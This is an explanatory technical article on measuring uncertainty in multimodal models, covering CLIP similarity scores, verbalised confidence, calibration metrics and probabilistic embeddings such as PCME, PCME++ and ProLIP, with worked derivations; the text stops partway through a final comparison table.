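# Probabilistic embeddings and verbalised confidence: two ways to measure uncertainty in multimodal models

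## Two kinds of model, two kinds of uncertainty, and how an estimate is scored

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that handles more than one type of data, most often images and text. Uncertainty estimation assigns a number to the model's output to indicate how far a user should trust it. With a good estimate, a hospital could send doubtful scans to a radiologist, and an image search engine could prompt the user for more detail when a query is vague.

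Researchers have developed two main ways to measure uncertainty in multimodal models, each for a different type of model. The first is for models that turn an image or a text into a vector, called an embedding, and it represents the input as a probability distribution instead of a single point. The second is for models that write text, and it asks the model to state how confident it is in its answer, which researchers call verbalised confidence. Researchers developed both because the numbers these models already produce, similarity scores and token probabilities, are poor measures of reliability, even though they look like suitable ones.

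### The dual encoder

A dual encoder consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for texts, that map their inputs into a shared space. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet using contrastive training (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

Contrastive training works on batches of N image-text pairs. The two encoders produce a vector for each image and each text, rescaled to length one so that it lies on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. The dot product of two such vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Comparing every image with every text gives an N × N table of cosine similarities, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and the N² − N mismatched pairs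 elsewhere.

The model multiplies every similarity in the table by a scale factor (the "temperature" parameter), which is learned during training and capped at 100 in Radford and colleagues' work. A softmax then turns each row into shares that add up to one, by exponentiating the scaled similarities and dividing each result by the row's total. The training loss for an image is low when its own caption has a share close to one, and the loss for each caption is calculated the same way from the columns. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 wrong ones.

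This objective rewards a true pair for scoring higher than the other pairs in its batch. It does not require a score of 0.8 to mean that a match is 80% likely, and in practice the scores fall in a narrow range far below 0.8. *Bayesian Fields* (Maggio and Carlone, 2025) measured CLIP's cosine similarity on a standard set of captioned photographs. The average was 0.243 for 32,000 matched pairs and 0.092 for 992,000 mismatched ones, with standard deviations of 0.035 and 0.039. Each set of scores followed an almost perfect bell curve.

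With two such curves, Bayes' rule can turn a score into a probability. If matches and mismatches are equally common, a score of 0.20 gives about a 96% chance of a match. If only one pair in twenty is a match, as Maggio and Carlone initially assume for objects in a scene, the same score gives about 56%. The result also depends on which data the curves come from. When Maggio and Carlone cropped image segments from footage of an apartment and paired them with texts that did not fit, the mismatched pairs averaged 0.20, a score that indicates a likely match among captioned photographs.

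Users of CLIP often get percentages differently. In zero-shot classification, which assigns labels without training on those labels, the user writes each candidate as a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and compares the image with all of them. The software multiplies the cosine similarities by 100 and passes them through a softmax (*Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, 2023). The resulting class probabilities are relative to the list of candidates, which the user can shorten or extend without retraining (*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, 2026).

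Suppose an image scores 0.25 against "dog" and 0.22 against "cat". The softmax gives "dog" 95%. Add "puppy" to the list, also at 0.25, and "dog" falls to 49%, although neither the image nor its similarity to "dog" has changed. If the image shows a fox and "fox" is not on the list, the softmax still divides 100% among the listed labels.

There is still a case for the softmax scores. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) describes the original model, before fine-tuning for a particular task, as strongly calibrated, meaning that its class probabilities stay close to its actual accuracy. This is compatible with the dog and puppy example because a softmax can match accuracy on average over a benchmark whose label list is fixed and always contains the right answer, but a deployed system may have neither guarantee.

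### The multimodal language model

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) describes the typical design. A vision encoder converts the image into a set of feature vectors, and a small trained component called a projector maps these into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the projected vectors, or "visual tokens", in the same sequence as the text.

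The vision encoder in a multimodal language model often comes from a dual encoder. *Where to Connect?* (2026) lists CLIP and SigLIP among the pretrained encoders that current models use. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) presents supplying visual features to such models as one of the main uses of its encoders, along with classification and retrieval (finding the image that fits a text, or the reverse). The two types of model therefore often share parts, but a dual encoder produces a similarity, while a multimodal language model produces an answer.

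It writes that answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | input) = p(token 1 | input) × p(token 2 | input, token 1) × …

This is a probability, but of a particular string of tokens. Twenty tokens at 95% each multiply to 36%, so a long answer gets a low probability even when each token was very likely. The probability also depends on wording. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer written in two ways. A model that is uncertain only about which form to use splits its probability between them, so it looks less certain of the answer than it is. A classifier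 avoids this problem because its labels form a closed list. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives open-ended output as one reason why the standard methods for classifiers do not carry over to text generation.

The text a model writes is a worse guide to its uncertainty than its token probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation both reward guessing. On a test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing has a higher expected score than leaving the answer blank, and developers tune their models to do well on such tests. The resulting guesses read much like answers based on evidence.

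For questions about images, evaluators can test this directly by withholding the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) introduced Phantom-0, a set of such questions with no images attached. Most models answered confidently 90–100% of the time, describing images that did not exist. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how often models give unsupported answers when the image is blank or unrelated to the question. The rate ranged from 0.450 to 0.882 across 15 configurations of 10 base models. Extra training reduced it to 0.029–0.181, which fits the paper's explanation that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so models never learn how to respond to them.

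Wang and colleagues tested whether the similarity between visual and text representations inside a language model shows if an answer rests on the image. They replaced the visual tokens with random noise in 13 models, and accuracy dropped by 38 to 50 percentage points. Yet four standard similarity measures did not reliably distinguish the noise from the real image, largely because visual and text tokens pass through the same weights, which push their representations in common directions.

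### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A model can be uncertain because the input does not determine the answer (aleatoric uncertainty) or because its training did not prepare it for that input (epistemic uncertainty).

*GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both kinds of uncertainty with a cat. The search query "a pet" matches a photograph of the cat, but it matches other photographs just as well. This uncertainty is aleatoric: more training would not help a model choose between the photographs, because the query does not contain the information. A sketch of the same cat may be clear to a person, but it is far from anything that a model trained without sketches has seen. This uncertainty is epistemic, and adding sketches to the training data would reduce it. An ordinary embedding records neither kind, because "a pet" and the sketch each become one point on the sphere,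 just like an unambiguous caption or a familiar photograph.

A standard formula separates the two. Let y be the output, x the input and θ the model's parameters, and suppose there are many plausible settings of θ given the training data. Then

H[y | x] = E[ H[y | x, θ] ] + I[y; θ | x]

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The left side is total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of each individual setting, and counts as aleatoric. The second is the mutual information between output and parameters, which measures how much the settings disagree, and counts as epistemic.

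Suppose ten separately trained copies of a model must each decide which of two photographs fits a caption. If every copy gives each photograph a probability of 50%, the averaged prediction has one bit of entropy, all of it aleatoric. If five copies instead give the left photograph 100% and the other five give the right photograph 100%, the average is still 50-50 and its entropy is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic because each copy's own prediction has zero entropy.

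The formula is hard to apply to large models because it needs a distribution over parameters. Liang and colleagues note that nobody can approximate this distribution for a large language model, because the model has too many parameters and they are often inaccessible. Practical methods therefore use substitutes. One is the model's stated confidence, but a stated confidence of 50% doesn't show whether the picture is ambiguous or the subject is unfamiliar.

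The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also not fixed. Liang and colleagues cite the case of two classes that overlap when a system measures one feature but no longer overlap once it measures a second. Similarly, if a blurred photograph is all there is, the doubt about what it shows is aleatoric, but a second photograph from closer up could remove it. The labels only make sense relative to a given input, set of possible outputs and family of models.

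### Scoring an estimate

To score an uncertainty estimate, an evaluator needs something to compare it with. Liang and colleagues distinguish confidence, the belief that a prediction is correct, from uncertainty, the spread of a model's predictions. They say only confidence has a true value to check against. In practice, most evaluations test both against correctness, which requires a rule for what counts as correct. The choice of rule can change the result. For example, exact matching would mark "$0.10" wrong if the reference answer is "10 cents". Liang and colleagues complain that papers often don't state their rule and then compare results obtained under different ones.

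Given the rule, each answer i has a confidence pᵢ between 0 and 1 and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Four measures are common in the literature.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, commonly ten of equal width. It then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers, so the best score is zero.

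The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)² over all answers. The best score is again zero, which a model gets only by giving 100% confidence to every correct answer and 0% to every wrong one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It uses only the order of the confidences. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

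Coverage at a given risk is the largest share of questions a system can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, while keeping the error rate on those answers at or below a limit r. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, put the ceiling on coverage at a/(1 − r) for a model with accuracy a, because a perfect ranking lets the system give all of its correct answers plus as many wrong ones as the limit allows. With 60% accuracy and a 20% limit, the ceiling is 75% of questions.

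Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets six right. All ten answers fall into one bin, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE is 0.30. The six correct answers each contribute 0.01 to the Brier score and the four wrong ones 0.81, for an average of 0.33. Every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Coverage at 20% risk is zero, because any confidence threshold either accepts all ten answers, with a 40% error rate, or rejects them all.

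If the developer restates all ten confidences as 60%, ECE drops to 0, a perfect result, and the Brier score improves to 0.24. AUROC stays at 0.5 and coverage stays at zero, because the user still cannot tell which four answers are wrong. In a third version of the same ten answers, the model gives 99% to each of the six correct ones and 95%, 94%, 93% and 92% to the four wrong ones.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Coverage at 20% risk |
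|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 99% for the six correct, 92–95% for the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The third version has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, but it is the only one whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. (Its coverage is 0.7 instead of 0.75 because 75% of ten answers is not a whole number.) A developer who checks some of its answers will notice that those at 99% are right and those at 95% or below are wrong, and can easily relabel the scale to match. Relabelling cannot fix the second version, because it gives all ten answers the same confidence.

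The Brier score partly reflects this. When every confidence is the same number c and the accuracy is a, the score equals (c − a)² + a(1 − a). In the example, lowering every confidence from 90% to 60% removes the first term, 0.09, but leaves the second, 0.24, because the confidences still don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

The same thing happens with real models. Seifi and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on twelve multimodal language models and five benchmarks, using a small calibration sample to convert each method's raw scores into probabilities of error. After the conversion, every method had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, as did a baseline that assigned the overall error rate to every answer. The Brier score still separated the methods, in much the same order as AUROC. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a method can pick out errors, and readers also need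 AUROC or coverage to judge this.

### The question each method answers

Kang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty scores that belong to an input from scores that belong to an input together with a particular answer. A probabilistic embedding provides the first kind. It represents the input as a distribution, usually a Gaussian with a mean and a variance, and the spread reflects how many things the input could match. This spread is available before the model retrieves or answers anything. Verbalised confidence, which the model may give as a number, a word or a refusal, is the second kind because it concerns how likely a particular answer is to be correct.

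One kind of uncertainty can be high when the other is low. The text "a pet" should get a wide embedding, but a search engine that returns a photograph of a cat for it is correct. A sharp photograph of a particular bridge should get a narrow embedding, but a model asked what year the bridge opened may still be guessing.

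## How an embedding can represent a distribution

### Many good matches, one label

Contrastive training treats every off-diagonal pair in a batch as a mismatch, but in real datasets many of those pairs do match. COCO Captions, a standard benchmark for image-text retrieval, has 123,287 photographs with five captions each, and it counts a caption as correct only for the photograph it was written for. *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with four photographs of baseball players and four captions. Every caption fits every photograph, so all 16 pairs are good matches, but COCO labels 12 of them as wrong.

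Such cases are common. Chun (2023) cites a re-annotation of COCO in *Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations*. It found that COCO had labelled as non-matches 88.2% of the images that fit a caption and 72.1% of the captions that fit an image. For each image that COCO matches to a caption, about seven others also fit that caption. Medical data have the same problem. Elallaf, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedProbCLIP* that one disease appears in many chest X-rays and that one radiology report may summarise several studies.

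A point embedding cannot fit labels like these well. Suppose two captions both describe a snowboarder in mid-air. A good text encoder gives them almost the same point. If a photograph is labelled as a match for the first caption and a mismatch for the second, it should lie both close to that point and far from it. A probabilistic embedding also lets the encoder adjust how widely it spreads each input over the space.

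### Hedged Instance Embedding

The training recipe behind today's methods comes from work on images alone. *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (Oh, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) studied pictures of handwritten numbers with some digits partly covered. If a two-digit number ends in 7 and its first digit could be a 1 or a 4, a point embedding must lie near "17", near "47" or somewhere in between. Their network instead outputs a Gaussian, with a separate mean and variance for each dimension of the embedding space.

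Training needs a probability that two inputs match. For two points z₁ and z₂, Oh and colleagues use

p(match) = sigmoid(−a‖z₁ − z₂‖ + b)

where ‖z₁ − z₂‖ is the distance between the points and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The network learns a and b. The first sets how sharply the probability falls with distance, and the two together set the distance at which it reaches 50%. For two distributions, the method draws eight samples from each, computes the probability for all 64 combinations and takes the average. The loss is −log p for a labelled match and −log(1 − p) for a mismatch. A second term, the information-bottleneck penalty, charges each distribution for departing from a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. It limits how much detail about the input the embedding can carry.

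For images of two-digit numbers embedded in two dimensions, nearest-neighbour classification accuracy on occluded images rose from 58.3% with points to 76.0% with distributions. On clean images it rose only from 87.1% to 87.9%, so the gain came mostly where the input was ambiguous. The test was small, though. Oh and colleagues used two or three dimensions for their main experiments because all methods scored in the upper 90s with more. They regard occlusion as aleatoric uncertainty, and in preliminary experiments their uncertainty measure detected occlusion better than classes absent from training.

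### PCME

Chun and colleagues extended the method to images and captions in a model called Probabilistic Cross-Modal Embedding (PCME). It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each with one output module for the mean and another for the variance. During training, it draws seven samples from each input's distribution, so comparing one image with one caption requires computing 49 distances.

Chun and colleagues analysed the gradient of this loss to explain why it encourages spread. For a labelled match, the closest sample pairs receive the most weight, and for a mismatch, the most distant pairs do. A few well-placed samples can therefore keep the loss low, while badly placed ones add little to it. When it is unclear where an input belongs, the encoder does better by spreading its samples over several places than by concentrating them in one.

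"Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval" reports tests of PCME on captioned photographs of birds, where matching by species gives a nearly complete set of correct pairs. The score was R-Precision, the share of correct items among the top r results for a query with r correct answers. For finding captions from images, PCME scored 26.3%, against 24.7% for the same architecture trained with means only. Ranking by the trained PCME's means alone still scored 26.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from training with distributions rather than from using the variances to rank results.

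On COCO, even that gain almost disappeared (34.1% against 34.0% on a version of R-Precision that accepts plausible matches). PCME also ranked the labelled caption first for only 44.2% of images, compared with 53.0% for VSRN, a point-embedding model with a more elaborate image encoder. *Uncertainty-based Cross-Modal Retrieval with Probabilistic Representations* (2022) later added distributions to VSRN and reported better precision than PCME and far better recall. This suggests that PCME's low recall came from parts of its design other than the distributions.

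### The closed-form distance

PCME++ (Chun, 2023) removes the need for sampling. It averages the squared distance between two distributions instead of the match probability, because the average squared distance has an exact formula.

Consider a single dimension, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent draws from the two distributions, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂². Their difference has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². The average square of any random quantity equals its squared mean plus its variance, so

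E[(Z₁ − Z₂)²] = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂²

Adding this up over all dimensions gives

d = E‖Z₁ − Z₂‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂)

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices and the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace of one matrix is the total variance of that embedding. The match probability is then

p = sigmoid(−a·d + b)

The distance from an embedding to itself is twice its total variance rather than zero, because two independent draws from a wide distribution rarely coincide.

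The formula gives the exact expected distance, but p is no longer the probability that Oh and colleagues defined, which averages match probabilities over sample pairs. Suppose half the sample pairs from two embeddings have a squared distance of 0 and half have a squared distance of 2, with a = 5 and b = 2. Averaging the two match probabilities gives 0.44, while averaging the distances first gives d = 1 and a match probability of only 0.05. PCME++ therefore rewards an embedding less than PCME does when only some of its samples are close to the match.

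In exchange, PCME++ trains faster than PCME, which took 33% longer on the same hardware with eight samples per input. With other settings equal, the closed-form distance also scored slightly higher on retrieval than PCME's sampled probability, at 534.5 against 532.0 on the sum of six recall rates (maximum 600).

In this formula, a query's variance adds the same amount to its distance from every candidate, so only the candidates' variances can change their order. A larger variance moves a candidate down the list. Chun uses this simple sum to combine PCME++ with standard fast search indexes, which was not possible with sampling.

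### How the labels change the variance

Let y be 1 for a labelled match and 0 for any other pair. The loss for one pair is

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to the input of the sigmoid is p − y, and that input falls by a for every unit of variance. If v is the total variance of either embedding in the pair,

∂L/∂v = a(y − p)

Training moves v against the gradient, so the variance grows when p is larger than y and shrinks when p is smaller. Over many pairs, an input's variance grows as long as the model predicts more matches for it than the labels show.

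Suppose a caption fits four images equally well, but only one is labelled as a match. The encoder places all four at a squared distance of 0.1 from the caption's mean, and the parameters are a = 5 and b = 2. (PCME++ starts both at 5 and adjusts them in training.) With zero variance, p = sigmoid(−0.5 + 2) = 0.82 for each image, but only 25% of the labels are positive. The gradient on the variance is 5 × (1 − 0.82) = 0.9 for the labelled image and 5 × (0 − 0.82) = −4.1 for each of the others. The average is −2.8, so training increases the variance.

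The variances stop growing when p reaches 0.25. At that point −5d + 2 = −1.10, so d = 0.62. The means account for 0.1 of this, so the caption and image variances must add up to about 0.52. The average loss over the four pairs falls from 1.33 to 0.56, the lowest possible value when the model cannot distinguish the image with the label from the others.

A point embedding can reach d = 0.62 only by moving the caption away from all four images, including the labelled one. For vectors of length one, the cosine similarity drops from 0.95 to 0.69. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-training* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which reuses the closed-form distance, likewise describes the best point for such a caption as lying at a moderate distance from every image it fits.

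The 2-Wasserstein distance, a common alternative, does not have this effect. It replaces the sum of the variances with ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖², which is zero whenever both inputs have the same spread. Training on a certain match then does not push either variance down. Chun compared the two distances on 1,500 artificial points in three classes, where 450 of the points switched randomly between two classes. With the closed-form distance, the average variance was 3.05 for the ambiguous points and 1.68 for the unambiguous ones. With the Wasserstein distance, the averages were 2.80 and 2.69. On COCO, training with the Wasserstein distance failed almost completely, with a recall sum of 121.1.

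### How often the ambiguity shows up in training

The four-image example assumes that all four images appear equally often in training. PCME++ trains on batches of 128 pairs. A caption's own photograph is always in its batch, but any other photograph from the 113,287 in the training set appears there only about once in 900 batches. A caption with three unlabelled look-alikes would hardly ever be compared with them, so its variance would barely grow. To reproduce the 25% in the example, a caption would have to fit about 2.4% of the training set, or some 2,700 photographs. This mechanism should therefore raise the variance a lot for very general captions, but only slightly for captions that fit a handful of near-duplicates.

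Chun acknowledges that small batches miss many confusing pairs, and adds "pseudo-positives" to compensate. If an unlabelled caption is at least as close to an image as the labelled one, an extra loss term with a weight of 0.1 treats it as a match. After the first pass through the data, about 260 of the 16,384 pairs in a batch qualified, or two per image, so batches do contain some confusing pairs. Pseudo-positives slightly improved retrieval, but they also weaken the loss's tendency to increase variance, because they change y from 0 to 1 for some of the pairs that cause it.

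The argument also holds only if the encoder cannot tell the four images apart. A large enough network could memorise which photograph belongs to which caption, so there would be no uncertainty for the variance to represent. Chun suspects that large point-embedding models do fit the wrong labels in this way. The evidence comes from comparing a medium-sized image encoder with a large one on the re-annotated COCO test set. With the large encoder, mean average precision (out of 100) fell from 41.1 to 35.6 for a model trained with CLIP's loss and from 41.7 to 20.2 for VSE∞, another point-embedding model, but stayed at 42.1 for PCME++. However, all models used optimisation settings that Chun had chosen for VSE∞ with a smaller encoder, so poor tuning may explain part of the drop.

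### Variance or a displaced mean?

A match probability of 0.25 does not show whether the caption has a wide distribution or a mean that lies further away. Written out for one image and one caption, the distance is

d = ‖μ(image) − μ(caption)‖² + v(image) + v(caption)

Each input's variance adds the same fixed offset to every pair that includes that input. For a single pair, a total variance of 0.52 has the same effect as increasing the squared distance between the means by 0.52.

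Ordinary points with two more coordinates could even reproduce the whole formula. Each caption would have the square root of its total variance in the first extra coordinate and zero in the second, while each image would have zero in the first and the square root of its total variance in the second. The squared distance between any image and any caption would then equal the PCME++ distance. But PCME++, like CLIP, rescales its mean vectors to length one, and a point on the resulting sphere cannot move away from everything at once. The variance lets the model increase an input's distance from all its possible matches together.

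The caption's pairs with other images, such as a near miss (a photograph of a skier for a caption about a snowboarder) and an unrelated photograph, therefore help to distinguish the two explanations. The table compares adding variance with turning the caption's mean towards a direction at right angles to all of these images, far enough to give the four good matches a probability of 0.25.

| Image | Cosine with the original mean | p at the start | p with added variance | p with a displaced mean |
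|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four good matches | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Near miss | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated image | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |

Both solutions fit the four matches equally well, but using the variance separates them better from the near miss. Turning the mean reduces high similarities more than low ones, which narrows the gap between good matches and near misses, while using the variance leaves the gap in squared distance unchanged. The other pairs therefore favour using the variance, but only mildly, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions there may be a better direction in which to turn the mean. Retrieval results are consistent with this. With the smallest image encoder, a mean-only version of PCME++ reached a mean average precision of 39.5, against 40.1 for the full model.

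Other pairs also affect how training divides the 0.52 between the caption and the images. Suppose one of the four photographs has a second, detailed caption that fits no other photograph. Training treats that pair as a certain match and reduces the photograph's variance, so most of the 0.52 has to come from the vague caption.

However, even a complete table of pairs cannot determine the overall level of the variances. Adding 0.1 to every caption's total variance and 0.1a to b leaves every match probability unchanged. A caption's total variance of 0.5 therefore means little by itself, and a user can only compare it with the variances of other captions in the same model. Experiments are needed to test whether these comparisons reflect real ambiguity.

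### Variance collapse

The labels do not fix the overall level of the variances, so without another constraint the variances can shrink to almost zero. Certain matches push them down, and a very small variance is hard to raise again because of how the encoders represent it. PCME++ predicts the logarithm of each variance, which keeps the variance positive, but the gradient of the matching loss with respect to log σ² is then a·σ²(y − p). If σ² is one millionth, this gradient is tiny however wrong the prediction is.

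The information-bottleneck penalty counteracts this. For a Gaussian with independent dimensions it equals

½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

summed over the dimensions. Its gradient with respect to log σ² is ½(σ² − 1), which approaches −½ as the variance goes to zero. The pressure to widen thus persists at small variances, where the signal from the labels fades. A weight β, set to 0.0001 in PCME++, keeps the penalty from overwhelming the matching loss.

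Chun and colleagues saw the collapse when they trained PCME on the bird photographs without the penalty. The average log σ for images was −13.01, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about two millionths. With the penalty, it rose to −3.84, a standard deviation of about 0.02. Retrieval of captions from images scored 10.56 without the penalty and 10.57 with it, so a developer who looked only at this score would not notice that the distributions had turned into points.

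The penalty improved the uncertainty estimates. Oh and colleagues measured how well uncertainty predicted classification errors for three-digit numbers with three-dimensional embeddings, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect. With the penalty, the correlation rose from −0.08 to 0.69 for clean images and from 0.18 to 0.55 for occluded images. Chun found a smaller effect on COCO, where the correlation between uncertainty and recall strengthened from −0.76 to about −0.94.

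Choosing β is a compromise. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a weight of 10⁻⁶ let the embeddings shrink almost to points, while 10⁻² pulled them towards the same standard Gaussian, which carries no information about the input. Chun also found that average variance rose with β. The variances a model outputs therefore depend partly on the developer's choice of β.

Later models have kept the penalty. *MixProLAP* (Nakagome, Lee and Chung, 2026) applies the closed-form distance to sounds and captions and uses the penalty to prevent collapse. Elallaf and colleagues combine the penalty with a hard limit that keeps each log-variance between −6 and 6.

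### The shape of the distribution

A full covariance matrix for a 1,024-dimensional embedding has 524,800 distinct entries. PCME and PCME++ keep only the 1,024 variances on the diagonal. Oh and colleagues also use diagonal covariances, but in much smaller embedding spaces. A diagonal Gaussian can have a different variance in each dimension, but it cannot represent correlations between dimensions.

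A network can partly adapt to this restriction by how it arranges the space. In Oh and colleagues' two-dimensional experiments, numbers that shared a digit lined up roughly parallel to an axis. A "52" with its first digit covered could then be represented by a long, narrow ellipse over the numbers ending in 2. A single Gaussian also has only one peak, so it cannot cover "17" and "47" without covering the space between them. Oh and colleagues tried a mixture of two Gaussians, but it classified occluded two-digit images no better than a single Gaussian did (75.7% against 76.0%).

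Giving each dimension its own variance helped in PCME. On the bird photographs, retrieval of captions from images scored 24.7% with means only, 25.7% with one variance shared by all 512 dimensions and 26.3% with a separate variance for each. PCME compares individual samples, so the direction in which a distribution spreads affects its match probabilities.

The closed-form distance of PCME++ depends on each covariance matrix only through its trace, which is the total variance. The diagonal assumption therefore doesn't affect the distance, since a tilted distribution with the same total variance would give the same result. The matching loss also depends on the 1,024 variances only through their sum, so it doesn't favour spreading an input along one dimension more than another. For a given sum, the bottleneck penalty is lowest when all the variances are equal. For example, one caption may say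 that a bird is sitting on a branch but not name its species, while another may name the species but not the place. PCME++ can make both embeddings wide, but the total variance used in its distance doesn't show which detail is missing.

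## Pre-training an image-text model on distributions

PCME++ learned from about 113,000 photographs, far fewer than the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. ProLIP (Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-training) applies the closed-form distance to datasets of CLIP's size and larger. Chun and colleagues presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025 as the first model trained on a billion-scale image-text dataset with only probabilistic losses. Earlier pre-training with PCME++ had reached 34% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

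### The uncertainty token

ProLIP's two encoders are transformers, networks that process an input as a sequence of tokens. For an image, each token represents a small patch. Such models often add a "class token" to the sequence and use its output as the embedding. ProLIP also adds an uncertainty token (UNC). The class token's output, rescaled to length one, is the mean of the distribution, and the uncertainty token's output is the logarithm of the variance in each of the 768 dimensions.

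PCME++ needs a separate attention block to predict its variances. In a model with 197 million parameters, Chun and colleagues compared this block with a token that serves the same purpose. The block added 28.9 million parameters, and the token added 0.6 million. Encoding 50,000 images took 78.5 seconds without variances, 78.6 seconds with the token and 80.1 seconds with the block.

A linear layer produces the log-variances. Its bias starts at −10, so each variance starts near e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045, and the total variance is about 0.035. With a bias of zero, each variance would start near 1 and the total near 768, which would far outweigh the cosine similarity, since that ranges only from −1 to 1.

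### The matching loss

ProLIP scores an image and a caption with

s = μ(image)·μ(caption) − ½(v(image) + v(caption))

where v is the total variance. The match probability is sigmoid(a·s + b), and the loss follows from it in the same way as in PCME++.

This score is the closed-form distance in another form. For means of length one, ‖μ(image) − μ(caption)‖² equals 2 − 2μ(image)·μ(caption). Adding the variances gives d = 2 − 2s, so s = 1 − d/2 and

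a·s + b = −(a/2)·d + (a + b)

PCME++ uses −a·d + b in the same place, so the two expressions differ only in how they write the scale and the constant. ProLIP starts with a = 10 and b = −10, which corresponds to −5d, while PCME++ starts with −5d + 5.

The formula that Chun and colleagues print has the wrong sign on b. It gives the match probability as sigmoid(a·s − b), so with b = −10 an unrelated pair with s near zero would start at 99.995%. With sigmoid(a·s + b), the pair starts at 0.0045%, close to the 0.006% of all image-caption combinations that are labelled matches in a batch of 16,384 pairs.

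The slip goes back to *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), which introduced this loss for the point-embedding model SigLIP. The paper's printed formula has the same sign, but its pseudocode adds b to the scaled similarity, with b starting at −10 because most pairs do not match. A developer who implements the printed formula should therefore start b at +10.

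The distance formula in the ProLIP paper contains another misprint. Its last term is ‖σ₁ + σ₂‖₁, a sum of standard deviations, but the trace requires a sum of variances. At the start of training, one input's 768 standard deviations add up to about 5.2, while its variances add up to 0.035. Nakagome and colleagues reuse the formula and state that σ stands for the variance.

Chun and colleagues found that a model with the uncertainty token did not train successfully with the PCME++ loss alone. In a smaller experiment, it reached 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet, which is chance level, while a model trained with ProLIP's matching loss reached 37.4%. They attribute the failure to rounding errors in the squared distances and to the use of binary cross-entropy instead of a log-sigmoid loss. The second explanation cannot be right algebraically, because 1 − sigmoid(x) equals sigmoid(−x), so the two losses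 are the same function. Other possible causes, besides rounding, are the starting values of a and b and the way the software averages over pairs.

Larger batches also help the mechanism that gives ambiguous captions wider distributions. For an average batch to contain three images that fit a caption but aren't labelled as matches, the caption has to fit only 0.018% of the training images, down from 2.4% in PCME++. But 0.018% is still about 200,000 of the 1.12 billion distinct images in ProLIP's training data, so the mechanism still favours general captions.

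### The inclusion loss

Chun and colleagues observed that the matching loss alone often produced variances that people would find odd. The distribution for a caption such as "photo" should be wide enough to cover all photographs, but sometimes it was too narrow. They added a second loss to enforce the expected order.

The loss uses a score for whether a distribution Z₁ with density p₁ lies inside a distribution Z₂ with density p₂:

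H(Z₁ ⊂ Z₂) = log ∫p₁²p₂ − log ∫p₁p₂²

Squaring a density emphasises its peak. The first integral is large when the peak of p₁ lies where p₂ is also high, and the second swaps p₁ and p₂. The loss is −log sigmoid(c·H), where c is a positive constant, so it falls as H rises.

For a narrow Gaussian with variance 1 and a wide one with variance 4, both centred on zero, the first integral is 0.053 and the second is 0.032, so H is log(0.053/0.032) = 0.49. The positive value indicates that the narrow distribution lies inside the wide one. Swapping the two distributions changes H to −0.49.

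KL divergence, the standard asymmetric measure for comparing two distributions, does not work here because it is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A loss that reduces it would make the wide distribution as narrow as the other. The table compares a Gaussian of mean 0 and variance 1 to four others.

| Second Gaussian | H (first inside second) | KL from first to second | KL from second to first |
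|---|---|---|---|
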